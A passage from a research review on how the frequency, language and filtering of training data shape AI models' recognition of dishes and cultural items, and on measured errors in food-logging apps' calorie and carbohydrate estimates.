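The researchers counted the documents that mentioned each dish together with its country of origin. They also calculated that count as a share of all documents that mentioned the dish with any country. In an invented example, a Georgian dish that appears with Georgia in 10,000 documents and with only Russia in 40,000 has a share of 20%, while one that appears with Georgia in 500 and with only other countries in 100 has a share of 83%, despite its much lower count.

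Both models were more accurate on dishes with higher counts, but accuracy rose more steeply with the share. This is weaker evidence than a direct comparison of correlations, because how steep a line looks depends partly on the graph's scales. Still, it suggests that extra text can reduce accuracy if it repeatedly mentions a dish alongside the wrong country.

To find out why some sentences mentioned dishes alongside the wrong countries, the researchers read 400 of them in each of three languages. Faulty scraping was a major cause in Russian and Ukrainian but not in English. Other sentences contained words with several meanings, irrelevant place names or mistakes about a dish's origin. Collecting more pages with the same software would repeat the scraping errors.

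Mixed language also seems to make answers less accurate. Many Ukrainians speak surzhyk, a blend of Ukrainian and Russian, and 41% of the dish mentions in the Ukrainian text used the Russian name. Qwen2 was worst at giving a dish's origin in Ukrainian when the dish's Ukrainian and Russian names were about equally common. The pattern was weaker in Llama. The text dates from 2019, before Russia's full-scale invasion changed many Ukrainians' feelings about using Russian.

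### Frequency and accuracy in image models

The broadest evidence on frequency comes from image models. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) counted how often 4,029 words for objects, scenes and actions, taken from 27 tests, appeared in five public training datasets. They counted an image and its caption only when the word matched both the caption and the output of an image-tagging program. This removes some false matches, such as a caption about a dog on a hot day when the search is for hot dogs.

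Across 34 models, results improved steadily with the logarithm of the count. For recognition, the relationship is roughly

accuracy = *a* + *b* log₁₀(number of examples),

so each tenfold increase in examples adds about the same number of points. If *b* were 5 points, going from 100 to 1,000 pictures of a dish would add 5 points, and the next 5 points would take another 9,000 pictures. On this pattern, extra pictures do the most good for the dishes that have the fewest.

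The researchers checked whether models do better on frequent items only because the training data contains near-copies of the test pictures. They removed the 50 million examples most similar to the tests from a set of 200 million and trained a model on the rest. Accuracy fell substantially, but the model still did better on items that appeared more often in its training data. The same pattern appeared in models trained entirely on computer-generated pictures and captions.

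Food is only a small part of this evidence. Food-101 was one of 17 recognition tests that the researchers averaged, and few of its 101 popular dishes are truly rare. The other tests included bird species and types of aircraft, which may be both rarer in captions and harder to tell apart than a pizza and a salad. *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?* (2026) has the same problem. It found that two models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, were less accurate on emotions with rarer names, but contempt, a rarer word than happiness, may also be harder to see in a face.

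The researchers also built a test from 290 of the rarest items, including eggnog, and found that models scored up to 20 points lower on it than on a standard test. The gap was smaller for larger models. An item that was rare in one training dataset was usually rare in the others too, with correlations between 0.63 and 0.97, so counts from a public dataset can be a rough guide to counts in private datasets.

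*GuessBench* (2025) used that kind of stand-in. It asked GPT-4o to guess what people had built in the game Minecraft and compared its accuracy with how often the answers occur in Dolma. The correlations were 0.85 and 0.77, depending on how the researchers grouped the answers. These are higher than the 0.38 to 0.59 that Rege and colleagues found for individual dishes, but they are correlations between group averages, which hide most of the variation between items. *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training* (2026) also grouped objects and still found low accuracy for some frequent groups.

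A test can also underestimate how familiar a model is with an item if it uses an uncommon name for it. In *The Neglected Tails in Vision-Language Models*, Parashar, Lin and colleagues (2024) searched captions for synonyms as well as official names. They used one language model to list the synonyms and another to remove irrelevant captions, such as those about tiger sharks in a search for tigers. They found that "ATM" is ten times as common in captions as "cash machine". Using the more common names made models more accurate on the same pictures without new training. A model that fails to match a photograph with "eru" might therefore succeed with "okazi soup", if more captions use that name.

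### Frequent names that models still misread

Accuracy can also be low for very common names, especially outside English. Naous and Xu (2025), in *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models*, tested this with 58,086 names of foods, places, people and other things from Arab and Western cultures. They put the names into Arabic passages based on social media posts, translated the passages into English, and asked models to pick out the name. For food, the model only has to recognise that a word names a dish.

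The table gives accuracy for Llama 3.3 and F1 scores for XLM-R, an older and much smaller model, all in percent.

| Model and type of name | Arabic text: Arab / Western | English text: Arab / Western |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, food | 84.1 / 84.7 | 95.8 / 98.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, places | 80.7 / 95.6 | 98.6 / 99.9 |
| XLM-R, food | 63.8 / 73.6 | 91.6 / 90.5 |
| XLM-R, places | 64.1 / 91.3 | 89.5 / 95.7 |

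Naous and Xu conclude that models favour Western names in Arabic and that the gaps are much smaller in English. This holds for places, and for food with XLM-R, but Llama 3.3 had almost no gap for food in Arabic and a slightly larger one in English.

The researchers counted the names in mC4 and found that models did best on those with roughly 1,000 to 100,000 mentions. Models did badly on names with fewer than ten mentions, as the long-tail explanation predicts, but also on those with more than a million. Many of these very frequent names are also ordinary Arabic words. Makloube, for example, is a rice dish that cooks turn upside down to serve, and its name also means "flipped". A model can read the word thousands of times without learning anything about the dish, yet a simple count would make the dish look well documented. "Lasagna" has only one meaning in Arabic, so its count doesn't have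 this problem.

The detailed test of double meanings used place names instead of dishes. Most models scored close to 90% on common Arab place names with one meaning, but even the largest barely reached 70% on names with several meanings. Accuracy on both food and places also fell when the same string of letters was common in Persian, Urdu or other languages that use Arabic script.

The way software splits text may add to the confusion. Badhe and colleagues list being split into several fragments as one disadvantage for rare names, but Naous and Xu found that models did worst on Arab place names that stayed whole. A model receives a whole word in the same form whether it is a name or an adjective, while an unusual sequence of fragments may help mark a word as a name.

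But double meanings don't explain everything about food. In another test, the researchers gave models sentences with a blank for an Arab item, such as one about cooking an Arab lunch, and checked whether the models gave a higher probability to Arab or Western names. Switching to English reduced the preference for Western names in most categories, but models still did poorly on food and drink in both languages. "Makloube" has no second meaning in English, so a shortage of English text about Arab food remains a possible cause there.

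## Experiments that change the training data and retrain the model

A correlation between how often dishes appear in training data and how well models handle them doesn't rule out other explanations. Researchers can eliminate many of these by training two models that differ only in their data and testing both on the same pictures. If a picture of adalu is hard to recognise, both models face the same difficulty, so it can't explain why one does better.

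The models also need the same design and the same amount of computation, because longer training usually improves a model regardless of its data. Researchers call this a compute-matched comparison. They may repeat it with different seeds, the numbers that set a model's random starting point, to see how much scores vary by chance.

### English captions against captions in every language

In *No Filter*, Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024) tested the common practice of training only on English captions. They trained SigLIP, a Google model that matches pictures with text, on three versions of WebLI, the smaller predecessor of WebLI-100B: one with only English captions, one with captions in all languages, and one with the same pictures as the second but every caption machine-translated into English. They trained three models on each version, using different random seeds, and each model processed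 10 billion picture-caption pairs. A typical run took 3.3 days on 256 of Google's specialised chips.

If **x** and **y** are SigLIP's lists of numbers for a picture and a caption, both scaled to length 1, the penalty for that combination is

log(1 + exp(*z*(−*t* **x** · **y** + *b*))),

where *z* is 1 if the two belong together and −1 if they don't, and the model learns *t* and *b* during training. Suppose *t* is 10 and *b* is 5. A picture of banku and its own caption then incur a penalty of 3.05 if their similarity is 0.2, but only 0.05 if it is 0.8. Training therefore pushes the similarity up. If a filter has removed every caption that names banku, the model never gets that push.

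The researchers had the models choose the best name for each picture in four culturally varied tests. Dollar Street has photographs of household objects from 63 countries, labelled with each household's monthly income. GLDv2 covers 884 landmarks, and GeoDE covers 40 types of common objects from six regions. MaRVL has pictures of concepts that native speakers of Indonesian, Mandarin, Swahili, Tamil and Turkish chose for their own cultures. For comparison, the researchers also tested the models on ImageNet and COCO, two standard tests with mostly Western pictures.

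| Test | English only | All languages | All languages, translated | Translated minus English only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dollar Street | 48.5% | 48.8% | 50.0% | +1.44 |
| GLDv2 landmarks | 43.8% | 46.2% | 49.5% | +5.62 |
| GeoDE | 91.8% | 92.0% | 92.8% | +1.02 |
| MaRVL concepts | 68.3% | 69.1% | 70.0% | +1.66 |
| ImageNet | 70.4% | 66.8% | 68.2% | −2.13 |
| COCO, finding the caption | 59.3% | 55.8% | 54.0% | −5.28 |

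All differences in the last column are statistically significant. The paper's text says both worldwide versions beat English-only data by a significant margin on all four varied tests. But without translation, the gains on Dollar Street and GeoDE were 0.3 and 0.2 points, well within the variation between runs. The tests use English names, so a model that learned many of its words in other languages is at a disadvantage.

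A model trained only on English data labelled the Milad Tower in Iran as Canada's CN Tower. Training on worldwide data instead corrected the mistake. Models make similar mistakes with dishes when they replace an unfamiliar one with a famous lookalike, which is a form of flattening.

English-only models recognised 29.9% of objects from households earning up to $200 a month and 62.4% from those in the highest income group, a gap of 32.5 points. Training on translated worldwide data narrowed the gap to 27.4 points. The language filter therefore accounts for about five points of the gap, and the rest has other causes. These could include other omissions from the data, or objects in poorer homes looking less like the standard version.

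The benefits were uneven. On Dollar Street, accuracy rose for Africa and South America and fell for Europe and North America. On MaRVL, it rose for the Indonesian, Turkish and Mandarin concepts but stayed about the same for Tamil and Swahili.

WebLI has about 10 billion pairs and only some of them are in English, so the English-only models must have seen some pairs more than once. Part of their disadvantage may come from this repetition rather than from the missing languages.

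In another test, Pouget and colleagues trained a simple classifier to guess a photograph's country from the numbers that SigLIP assigned to the picture. With ten example photographs per country, it correctly identified the country for 16.4% of GeoDE pictures using the English-only model and 26.2% using the translated worldwide one. The untranslated version scored almost the same, at 26.3%, because this test doesn't involve captions. English-only training thus seems to leave a model less able to recognize the visual details that distinguish countries, in addition to limiting the foreign names it learns.

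### Finishing with English

Developers often judge models by ImageNet and COCO, so they have a reason to keep the English-only filter. Pouget and colleagues therefore tried training on translated worldwide data first and English data last. They also tried the reverse order and mixing the two throughout. In this table, "worldwide" means the translated data.

| Training data | Landmarks | ImageNet |
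|---|---|---|
| English only | 43.8% | 70.4% |
| Worldwide, then English for the last sixth | 45.9% | 70.3% |
| Mixed throughout, five parts English to one part worldwide | 46.4% | 70.3% |
| English, then worldwide for the last third | 49.2% | 68.4% |
| Worldwide only | 49.5% | 68.2% |

Finishing training on English data brought the ImageNet score back to the English-only level, but the model kept only about two of the 5.6 points that worldwide data had added on landmarks. Mixing the data did slightly better on landmarks. But finishing with English often takes only about 50,000 steps, while training a new model takes more than 12 times as many.

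The researchers also argue that a model trained first on English data doesn't catch up on cultural tests when it gets worldwide data later, but on the landmark test it did catch up if the later training was long enough. The model scored 46.2% when worldwide data made up the last sixth of training. When worldwide data made up the last third, it scored within 0.3 points of the model trained on worldwide data from the start. The researchers give no margins of error for these mixtures, so small differences mean little.

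### A hundred billion pairs

Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues varied the number of different image-text pairs in the training data while keeping each language's and country's share roughly the same. They used the full WebLI-100B dataset and random samples of 1 billion and 10 billion pairs from it. Every model was trained on 100 billion pairs in total, counting repeats, so the smallest sample was repeated about 100 times, while the full dataset was used once. The study therefore tests whether models learn rare material better from a larger number of different examples, even when its share of the data stays the same.

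The benefit was large for rare languages. Telugu, a language of southern India, accounts for roughly 360,000 pairs in the smallest sample and 36 million in the full dataset. A medium-sized model found the right Telugu caption for 3.9% of pictures after training on the smallest sample, 23.3% with 10 billion pairs and 30.3% with 100 billion. Telugu's share of the data was the same each time, so the number of different examples matters as well as the share. Similarly, repeating a few hundred photographs of a dish may be a poor substitute for collecting new ones.

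The medium-sized model also got better at identifying which country a Dollar Street photograph came from. With ten examples per country, its accuracy rose from 35.9% when trained on 10 billion pairs to 41.7% when trained on 100 billion. The small and large models improved by 3.7 and 5.4 percentage points.

The models improved much less at naming objects. When the training data grew from 10 billion to 100 billion pairs, the medium-sized model gained one point on GeoDE and less than one on landmarks, and it lost almost one on Dollar Street. The paper reports a significant improvement in cultural diversity overall, but most of it comes from guessing locations. A model can therefore get better at recognizing that a photograph comes from Ghana without getting better at naming what is in it.

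The paper also says that the larger dataset reduces disparities between groups, but its figures for Dollar Street give little support for this. The table shows the accuracy gap, in percentage points, between the highest and lowest income groups.

| Model size | 1 billion pairs | 10 billion pairs | 100 billion pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 32.5 | 29.9 | 29.0 |
| Medium | 29.7 | 29.8 | 30.4 |
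| Large | 32.2 | 33.0 | 32.1 |

Increasing the training data from 10 billion to 100 billion pairs narrowed the gap by 0.9 points for two models and widened it by 0.6 for the third. On GeoDE, the gap between the best and worst regions shrank for every model, by 0.3 to 1.2 points. For the small model, this was partly because accuracy on European pictures fell from 94.0% to 93.3%, while accuracy on African pictures rose only from 88.4% to 88.8%.

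These gains may not reach the models that people talk to. SigLIP matches pictures with text but doesn't write answers, so developers often use it to process pictures inside a larger model. The researchers built it into PaliGemma, a Google model that answers questions about images, and found no consistent improvement as the dataset grew. On a task that uses MaRVL's pictures, scores stayed between 76.2% and 77.0%. PaliGemma received further training before the tests, which may have hidden differences between the versions.

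### What quality filters remove

Filters can hurt cultural tests in two ways: by discarding other languages, and by discarding unusual pictures within English. To isolate the second effect, Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues compared three datasets of 5 billion pairs each. The first was a random sample of English pairs. For the second, they used CLIP to choose English pairs whose picture and caption matched well. For the third, they trained their own filter on web data to recognise good matches. These are the results after training on 30 billion pairs:

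| Selection | ImageNet | Dollar Street objects | Landmarks | Dollar Street, guessing the country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random English pairs | 75.7% | 50.6% | 55.8% | 27.5% |
| CLIP filter | 76.1% | 48.6% | 53.6% | 17.2% |
| The researchers' own filter | 73.6% | 52.9% | 29.8% | 12.2% |

Training on the pairs CLIP selected, rather than on a random sample of the same size and language, raised the ImageNet score by less than half a point and lowered the score for guessing countries by about ten points. Because size and language were the same, CLIP's selection must account for most of the drop. CLIP plausibly gives low scores to pictures of things that were rare in its own training data, so its gaps carry over to the next model.

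The other filter improved the naming of household objects by more than two points but cut accuracy on landmarks by 26 points. A filter that looks harmless on one cultural test can therefore do great damage on another. Dishes may be more like landmarks than household objects, because a caption isn't much use without the dish's particular name, such as banku or eru. The researchers did not test dishes separately, though, so this comparison is only a guess.

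Even a filter trained on worldwide data doesn't remove the effect of language. Pouget and colleagues used such a filter to discard about 60% of their data. Models trained on translated worldwide data still scored 2.2 points higher on Dollar Street and 2.5 points higher on landmarks than models trained on English-only data. On GeoDE, the scores were almost the same.

### Giving rare languages more weight

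Seven languages in WebLI-100B (Bengali, Filipino, Hindi, Hebrew, Maori, Swahili and Telugu) together make up 0.8% of its pages. Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues raised each to 1% of the training data by repeating its examples, and kept the original mix for the remaining 93%. This increased Swahili's share 22-fold.

With the full dataset, the medium-sized model's average accuracy at matching pictures and captions rose from 25.0% to 29.9% in these languages and fell by only 0.3 points in the more common ones. Among the larger languages of the group, Swahili gained the most from rebalancing. The model found the right Swahili caption for 34.2% of pictures, up from 20.5%. Hindi, which already had more data, hardly changed on that task. The researchers note that the overall multilingual gain agrees with *Meta CLIP 2* (Chuang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a recipe for training on picture-caption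 pairs from around the world.

Better language skills did not reliably improve the models' cultural knowledge. Rebalancing slightly raised the average error on the six cultural tests when the dataset had 1 billion or 10 billion pairs, and lowered it only with 100 billion, from 44.0% to 43.3%. Even then, results improved on three tests and worsened on the other three. Accuracy on African objects in GeoDE fell by almost a percentage point, even though the rebalanced data contained more Swahili.

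The language test measures little cultural knowledge. It has 100 pictures for each of 36 languages, and Pouget and colleagues found that tourists had probably taken most of the pictures from non-Western countries. Of the 100 pictures for Arabic-speaking places, 12 show cars. A model can get better at matching these pictures with Swahili captions without learning anything about what Swahili speakers eat.

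### Translating captions before filtering

A filter can favour English even when it isn't designed to. Nguyen, Wallingford and colleagues (2024), in *Multilingual Diversity Improves Vision-Language Representations*, started with 128 million image-caption pairs from Common Crawl, about a third of them in English. They kept the 20% of pairs that an automatic filter scored as the best matches between caption and image, and 58% of those were in English. When they translated all the captions into English and ran the same filter again, pairs originally in English made up 43% of the selection, and about a third of the selected images had not been selected the first time.

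The researchers trained CLIP models on each selection, keeping the design and amount of training the same. Translating first, they report, raised accuracy on GeoDE by 4.2 points on average and by 5.5 points for African pictures. Those figures are for models trained on the best 30% of the pool, the setting with the largest gain. The table gives accuracy for the region where the model did worst, which was Africa in the main comparison.

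| Share of pairs kept | Original captions | Translated before filtering | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 68.8% | 70.9% | 2.1 |
| 30% | 66.3% | 71.8% | 5.5 |
| 40% | 66.9% | 70.9% | 4.0 |

With the original captions, the filter worked best when it kept 20% of the data, so a developer who had tuned the filter would have gained less from translation than the headline figure. Training ten times as long also reduced the gain at the 30% setting, from 5.5 points to 2.9. Translation still helped in every comparison, and it improved accuracy on Dollar Street for every income group.

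Two experiments help explain why translation worked. When Nguyen and colleagues kept the pictures from the original selection and translated their captions, accuracy fell, so translation helped only when they also reran the filter. In the other experiment, they kept the newly selected pictures but replaced the translated captions with ones written by a model. Accuracy in the worst region was then 69.6% at the 20% setting and 70.3% at the 30% setting, below the results with translated captions but above those with the original selection. Both the new pictures and the captions people had originally written for them seem to have helped.

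The large gain for Africa is harder to explain. African languages make up little of the data, and translation added more pairs from European languages than from African ones, so the improvement can't come mainly from extra African captions. Perhaps more varied pictures of stoves and chairs help a model recognise unfamiliar versions of them from anywhere. If so, some of the harm to under-represented places comes from a general lack of variety, and developers could reduce it without collecting much data from those places. More variety is less likely to help a model learn a dish's name, which it can't infer from other dishes.

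Unlike Pouget and colleagues, Nguyen and colleagues found that more worldwide data also improved results on ImageNet, by 1.3 points when each method used its best setting. Their starting pool was much smaller than WebLI, and its best English-only selection had just 16 million pairs, so data in other languages may have made up for a shortage that WebLI doesn't have.

Machine translation could also remove food names from captions. If it turned *makloube* into "flipped", for example, the picture would stay in the training data without the dish's name. The researchers translated a sample of captions into English and back to measure how much of the meaning survived. Similarity to the original averaged 0.63 out of 1, but it was 0.88 for Bengali and 0.27 for Marathi, another major Indian language.

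### How far the results apply to food

The cultural tests in these studies consist mostly of household objects and landmarks. Nguyen and colleagues did include Food-101 among their 38 tests, but it covers 101 popular dishes, so we can learn little from it about neglected ones. For Dollar Street, Pouget and colleagues used only the 96 topics that they could match to ImageNet categories, so a model has to recognise a familiar kind of object in an unfamiliar home. Landmarks are more like dishes because each has its own name, but a landmark looks much the same in every photograph, while stews with the same name can look quite different depending on the cook. MaRVL includes food, but Pouget and colleagues report its results only as a total and by language, so we can't tell whether there was a large gain for food or none.

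The experiments also change many things at once. Removing a language filter, for example, alters the places, subjects and styles of millions of pictures. To show that having few pictures of a dish causes mistakes about it, researchers would have to add or remove only pictures of that dish. Chan and colleagues did something similar for the names of countries, but not for dishes.

### Removing dishes from the training data

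An experiment in *Mitigating Cross-modal Representation Bias for Multicultural Image-to-Recipe Retrieval* comes closer. Wang, Ngo and colleagues took data from Recipe1M, the predecessor of Recipe1M+, and removed 78 categories of dish, including every recipe for pizza, burgers and pancakes. They trained a model on the remaining data to find the recipe for a photographed dish, then tested it on the dishes they had removed.

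With pizza and pancakes removed from the training data, the right recipe had a median rank of 23 for pizza and 32 for pancakes among 50,000 recipes. A version trained on all the dishes had a median rank of 15 across the whole test. The researchers don't report that version's results for pizza or pancakes alone, so it is uncertain how much removing them hurt the results. The model's image encoder had also been trained on ImageNet beforehand, which may have included pictures of some of the dishes.

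The mistakes are more informative than the ranks. An improved version of the model often confused pizza with frittatas and pies, which look similar and were still in the training data. Even a dish as famous as pizza can be mistaken for similar ones when its recipes are missing. This supports the idea that gaps in the data lead models to merge dishes, and it suggests that non-Western food is not inherently harder for models.

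### Correcting the model instead of the data

Wang, Ngo and colleagues mainly tested a way to improve a model without new data. A photograph of a curry shows the chicken but not the cumin, so a model that learns by matching photographs with recipes tends to neglect seasonings and cooking methods that leave little visible trace. It then has trouble telling similar recipes apart.

Their method predicts the missing details and adds them to the picture's list of numbers. If **r** represents the recipe, **i** the picture, **g** the predicted ingredients and **a** the predicted cooking actions, the match is

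**r** · (**i** + **g** + **a**).

To calculate **g**, the program drops any ingredient with a probability of 0.5 or less and rescales the others to add up to 1. If rice paper has a probability of 0.9 and prawns 0.6, their weights become 0.6 and 0.4. Each cuisine has its own list of common ingredients and actions, so rice paper can be on the Vietnamese list without affecting the Indian one.

The researchers tested the method on their Cookpad recipes, again with dishes absent from the training data. The table shows the median rank of the right recipe (lower is better) before and after the correction, for two of the three starting models.

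| Cuisine | Training examples | OpenCLIP, before / after | M-CLIP, before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesian | 18,001 | 14.9 / 13.8 | 35.5 / 28.0 |
| Thai | 16,833 | 5.9 / 5.0 | 30.9 / 24.5 |
| Vietnamese | 15,045 | 25.0 / 18.9 | 123.7 / 99.6 |
| Malaysian | 13,099 | 11.0 / 9.9 | 29.6 / 23.2 |
| Indian | 10,618 | 74.8 / 63.9 | 373.5 / 276.1 |

Every cuisine improved with both models. The researchers conclude that the method helps cuisines with less data most. This holds when improvement is counted in places, since with M-CLIP, Indian recipes moved up by nearly 100 places and Thai ones by about six. But a recipe in 374th place has much more room to rise. As a proportion, M-CLIP's median ranks improved by about a fifth for four of the cuisines and by a quarter for Indian food. With OpenCLIP, Thai and Indian food both improved by 15%.

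The correction left most of the gap between cuisines in place. With the better starting model, half of the Indian photographs still had at least 60 wrong recipes ranked above the right one. The method also helped on Recipe1M, where most of the food is Western, so it addresses a general problem with food pictures. With the weakest starting model on that dataset, the right recipe came first among 10,000 for 35.5% of photographs, up from 29.9%. Because the training recipes were the same before and after the correction, the gains don't measure how much the shortage of Indian recipes had reduced accuracy.

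### Further training on food

Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller dataset, is a cheaper way to add knowledge of particular dishes. *OliveGemma* (Tsiknakis, 2026) describes a version of PaliGemma 2 adapted to Mediterranean and European food. Its training data includes 17,340 pictures from three European research projects, divided into 216 categories with an average of 80 pictures each. Tsiknakis used these to create 102,642 questions and answers about the dishes, their ingredients and how to tell similar ones apart. The model was fine-tuned with LoRA, a method that leaves a model's existing numbers unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones.

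The resulting model gave exactly the right set of likely ingredients 90.8% of the time. When allowed three or five guesses at a dish, it did better than the leading general models in the comparison, and only DenseNet-121, an older kind of image classifier, beat it. A few dozen good pictures per dish can therefore help a lot. The Kenyan dataset has far more for each of its 13 foods, so a similar project would be feasible for those foods at least. But this kind of fine-tuning helps the cuisines whose researchers have collected the pictures, and in this case those cuisines were European.

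WorldCuisines offers training material for a much wider range of countries. Winata and colleagues released 1.08 million training questions along with their tests, but they used only the tests, to evaluate existing models. As with the tests, the number of questions overstates their variety, since each of the four kinds of question draws on only about 3,400 to 3,600 pictures. The training questions also use the same Wikipedia-based list as the tests, so they have the same gaps.

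Winata and colleagues used different dishes in the training questions and the tests. This stops a model from scoring well by memorising the answers, but it also means the model can't learn the names of the tested dishes from the training set. Any improvement would have to come from more general skills, such as using a stated location or comparing similar options. To find out whether a model can learn a neglected dish, researchers would need to train it on some pictures of that dish and test it on others.

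## Errors about food in products people use

A model's mistakes about food matter more when someone acts on them, but few studies track what happens then. Researchers measure harm when they record a bad effect on people, such as low blood sugar after a wrong insulin dose. They measure error when they compare an app's answer with a reference, such as a weighed meal, without checking what happens to the user. An anecdote is a case someone reports without counting how often it happens. Most evidence about food apps is measured error.

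### Calorie estimates from photographs

Food-logging apps record what a person eats, and some estimate the calories from a photograph. In *Evaluating the Quality and Comparative Validity of Manual Food Logging*, Li, Yin and colleagues (2024) screened 800 top-ranked listings in Australia's Apple and Google app stores. At the University of Sydney, they tested seven apps that could recognise food in a picture, giving each one 22 photographs of food and drink with 39 components in total.

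MyFitnessPal identified 97% of the components, Fastic 92%, HealthifyMe 90%, Foodvisor 87% and HitMeal 62%. Lose It! and FatSecret each identified 46%. The scoring was generous for mixed dishes, because an app that named the whole dish correctly got credit for every component. An app that named bibimbap, a Korean rice dish, got six of the 39 points even if it couldn't list any of the ingredients.

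Four of the apps also estimated calories. The table shows how far each estimate was above or below the researchers' figure for the seven mixed dishes.

| Dish | Reference | MyFitnessPal | Foodvisor | HealthifyMe | Fastic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eggs on buttered toast | 388 kcal | −35% | −34% | +10% | −23% |
| Spaghetti Bolognese | 356 kcal | −13% | −30% | +25% | +26% |
| Hamburger | 549 kcal | −45% | +1% | −29% | −18% |
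| Beef and vegetable stir-fry | 359 kcal | −39% | −47% | +66% | −12% |
| Beef pho | 340 kcal | +16% | +49% | +12% | +3% |
| Bibimbap | 263 kcal | +270% | +8% | +125% | −5% |
| Pearl milk tea | 620 kcal | −55% | Not recognised | −76% | −49% |

In Nutrition Insight's *Non-Western diets harder to track using AI-powered health apps, expert warns* (2024), Juliana Chen, who led the research, said that apps had failed to identify the components of pho and pearl milk tea and had underestimated energy by up to 76%. That figure comes from one app's estimate for the tea, but all four apps overestimated the energy in the pho.

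The median error was 47% for the Asian dishes and about 26% for the Western ones, but most of that difference comes from the tea. Without it, the median for the Asian dishes is about 28%. The tea was the full-sugar version, and a photograph can't show how much sugar is dissolved in a drink. Fastic was more accurate on the stir-fry, pho and bibimbap than on any of the Western dishes.

The bibimbap results are harder to dismiss. MyFitnessPal estimated nearly 1,000 kcal for a bowl that had about 260. The test recipe had no meat or egg, so the app may have used figures for a larger or richer version. That would be a form of flattening, because the app would have substituted a standard recipe for the one being tested.

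These errors were measured, but the test used one photograph of each of seven dishes, which is too few to establish a general gap between cuisines. Pho and bibimbap are also famous dishes, and the test included no African or Latin American ones.

### Foods that users look up by name

Li and colleagues also tested 16 apps in which users search for each food and enter it themselves. The researchers wrote three-day food diaries for a Western diet, an Asian diet and a diet that followed Australian guidelines. On average, the apps overestimated the energy in the Western diet by about 250 kcal a day and underestimated it in the Asian diet by about 360 kcal. If half of an app's users ate the Western diet and half ate the Asian one, these errors would partly cancel, giving an average error of only about −60 kcal a day, although the typical error for each group would be several times larger.

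These errors didn't involve an image model. The researchers note that most popular apps rely on a US government food database with few Asian foods, so users have to pick a substitute. Portion sizes may also be limited, for example to one standard takeaway box of pad thai. The database and the training data have similar gaps, but each would have to be filled separately. Unfamiliar food also can't be the only cause, because all 16 apps underestimated the energy in the diet based on Australian guidelines, by about 230 kcal on average.

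The most worrying figures in Chen's interview also come from foods the researchers entered by hand. Carbohydrates supplied 46% of the energy in the Asian diet, but Fastic reported 69% and Lose It! reported 29%. Chen warned that such errors could lead people with diabetes to take the wrong dose of insulin. The warning is reasonable, but the study had no patients and didn't measure blood sugar.

### Carbohydrate estimates in Singapore

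Lian, Lian and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test of photographs in *Comparative accuracy of automated carbohydrate estimation using NutriDish and ChatGPT-5*. They collected 150 foods from restaurants, homes, shops and hawker centres (large halls of food stalls) in Singapore. A dietitian weighed each food and calculated its carbohydrates, and the researchers compared those figures with estimates from ChatGPT-5 and NutriDish, an app designed for Asian food.

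They count an error of up to 10 g of carbohydrate as acceptable, but an error of about 20 g can noticeably affect blood sugar. Suppose someone takes one unit of insulin for every 10 g of carbohydrate. If an app overestimates the carbohydrate in their lunch by 20 g, they take two units too many and risk low blood sugar.

ChatGPT-5 was within 10 g for 69.3% of the foods and NutriDish for 80.7%. NutriDish draws on Singaporean food data, which may explain some of its advantage, but it also uses two set camera angles and an object of known size to judge portions. Its median error was only 0.1 g on the 44 packaged products, although their nutrition labels weren't visible, and the researchers suspect that its training data included those products. On the other 106 foods, it was within 10 g for 76%.

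NutriDish seemed much less accurate for meals with several components, with 65% of its carbohydrate estimates within 10 g, compared with 91% for single foods. Part of that difference is due to portion size, since the meals had about 50% more carbohydrate on average. The average percentage error was 24% for the meals and 21% for the single foods.

The researchers left out soups, drinks and dishes mixed with sauce because portions are hard to judge by eye, so the results don't cover laksa (a noodle soup) or many curries. They also dropped 12 foods, including some cakes and buns, because no nutrient database had figures for them, which shows that gaps in local food data can limit the test as well as the app.

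This error was also measured, and it suggests that some people in Singapore would get poor estimates. Without a matching set of Western meals, it can't show that their estimates would be worse than those people elsewhere would get. The researchers didn't study insulin doses or blood sugar.

Apps can also do well on Asian food when their makers build them for it. *Automatic Image Recognition Meal Reporting Among Young Adults* describes a trial with 42 young adults at a university in Taiwan. It reports that a locally developed app recognised 17 dishes from photographs with 86% accuracy, compared with 68% for an earlier version in which users named the dishes aloud.

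### What newer models still can't see

General models have improved since the Sydney test, but they still make large errors on individual meals. Li (2026), in *Small Average Error, Wide Individual Error*, tested eight current models, including Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 astra and Gemini 4 Argon, on 802 weighed meals from a feeding trial in Perth, Australia. With only a photograph taken before the meal, the models' average errors ranged from 22% to 30% of the energy in an average meal. Adding a photograph of the leftovers reduced this to 17% to 25%.

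Five of the models estimated a whole day's calories with an average error close to zero. But errors on individual days varied widely, and only Gemini 3.8 Flash kept about 95% of days within 30% of the true figure. Its range was −28% to +27%, so if someone ate 2,000 kcal in a day, its estimate could plausibly be from 1,440 to 2,540. These results, which come from one trial's laboratory-prepared meals, provide a baseline for judging errors on other cuisines, since a 25% error on a plate of jollof rice may be no larger than an app's usual error.

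Extra information about a meal can improve an AI model's calorie estimate more than a better view of the food. *Image-Based Dietary Energy and Macronutrients Estimation with ChatGPT-5* reports that the average error fell from 123 kcal with the picture alone to 53 kcal when the researchers also supplied full details of the meal. The number of ingredients was only weakly related to the error, which is evidence against the idea that Asian dishes are hard to estimate simply because they mix many ingredients.

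But a model may also need to have learned about the ingredients. *NutriVision* (Anand, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that estimates calories, weight, fat, carbohydrates and protein from a photograph and a list of ingredients. Its average error was 13.6%. When the researchers blanked out the list, the error rose to 27.4%, partly because they had trained the model to rely on the list.

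NutriVision's developers trained and tested it only on Nutrition5k, the mostly Western cafeteria dataset, and don't claim that it works across cuisines. They expect it to do worse on Chinese food because it processes ingredient names with CLIP, whose training data they consider strongly Western. They plan to test this prediction on a dataset of mostly Chinese meals. *Efficacy of FiberMore, an AI-Based mHealth Intervention to Increase Dietary Fiber Intake*, the plan for a trial with diabetes patients, includes a warning that recognition models may misidentify regional and home-cooked dishes because developers usually train them on popular foods. The warning is plausible, but the researchers don't measure the effect.

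### Writing suggestions about food

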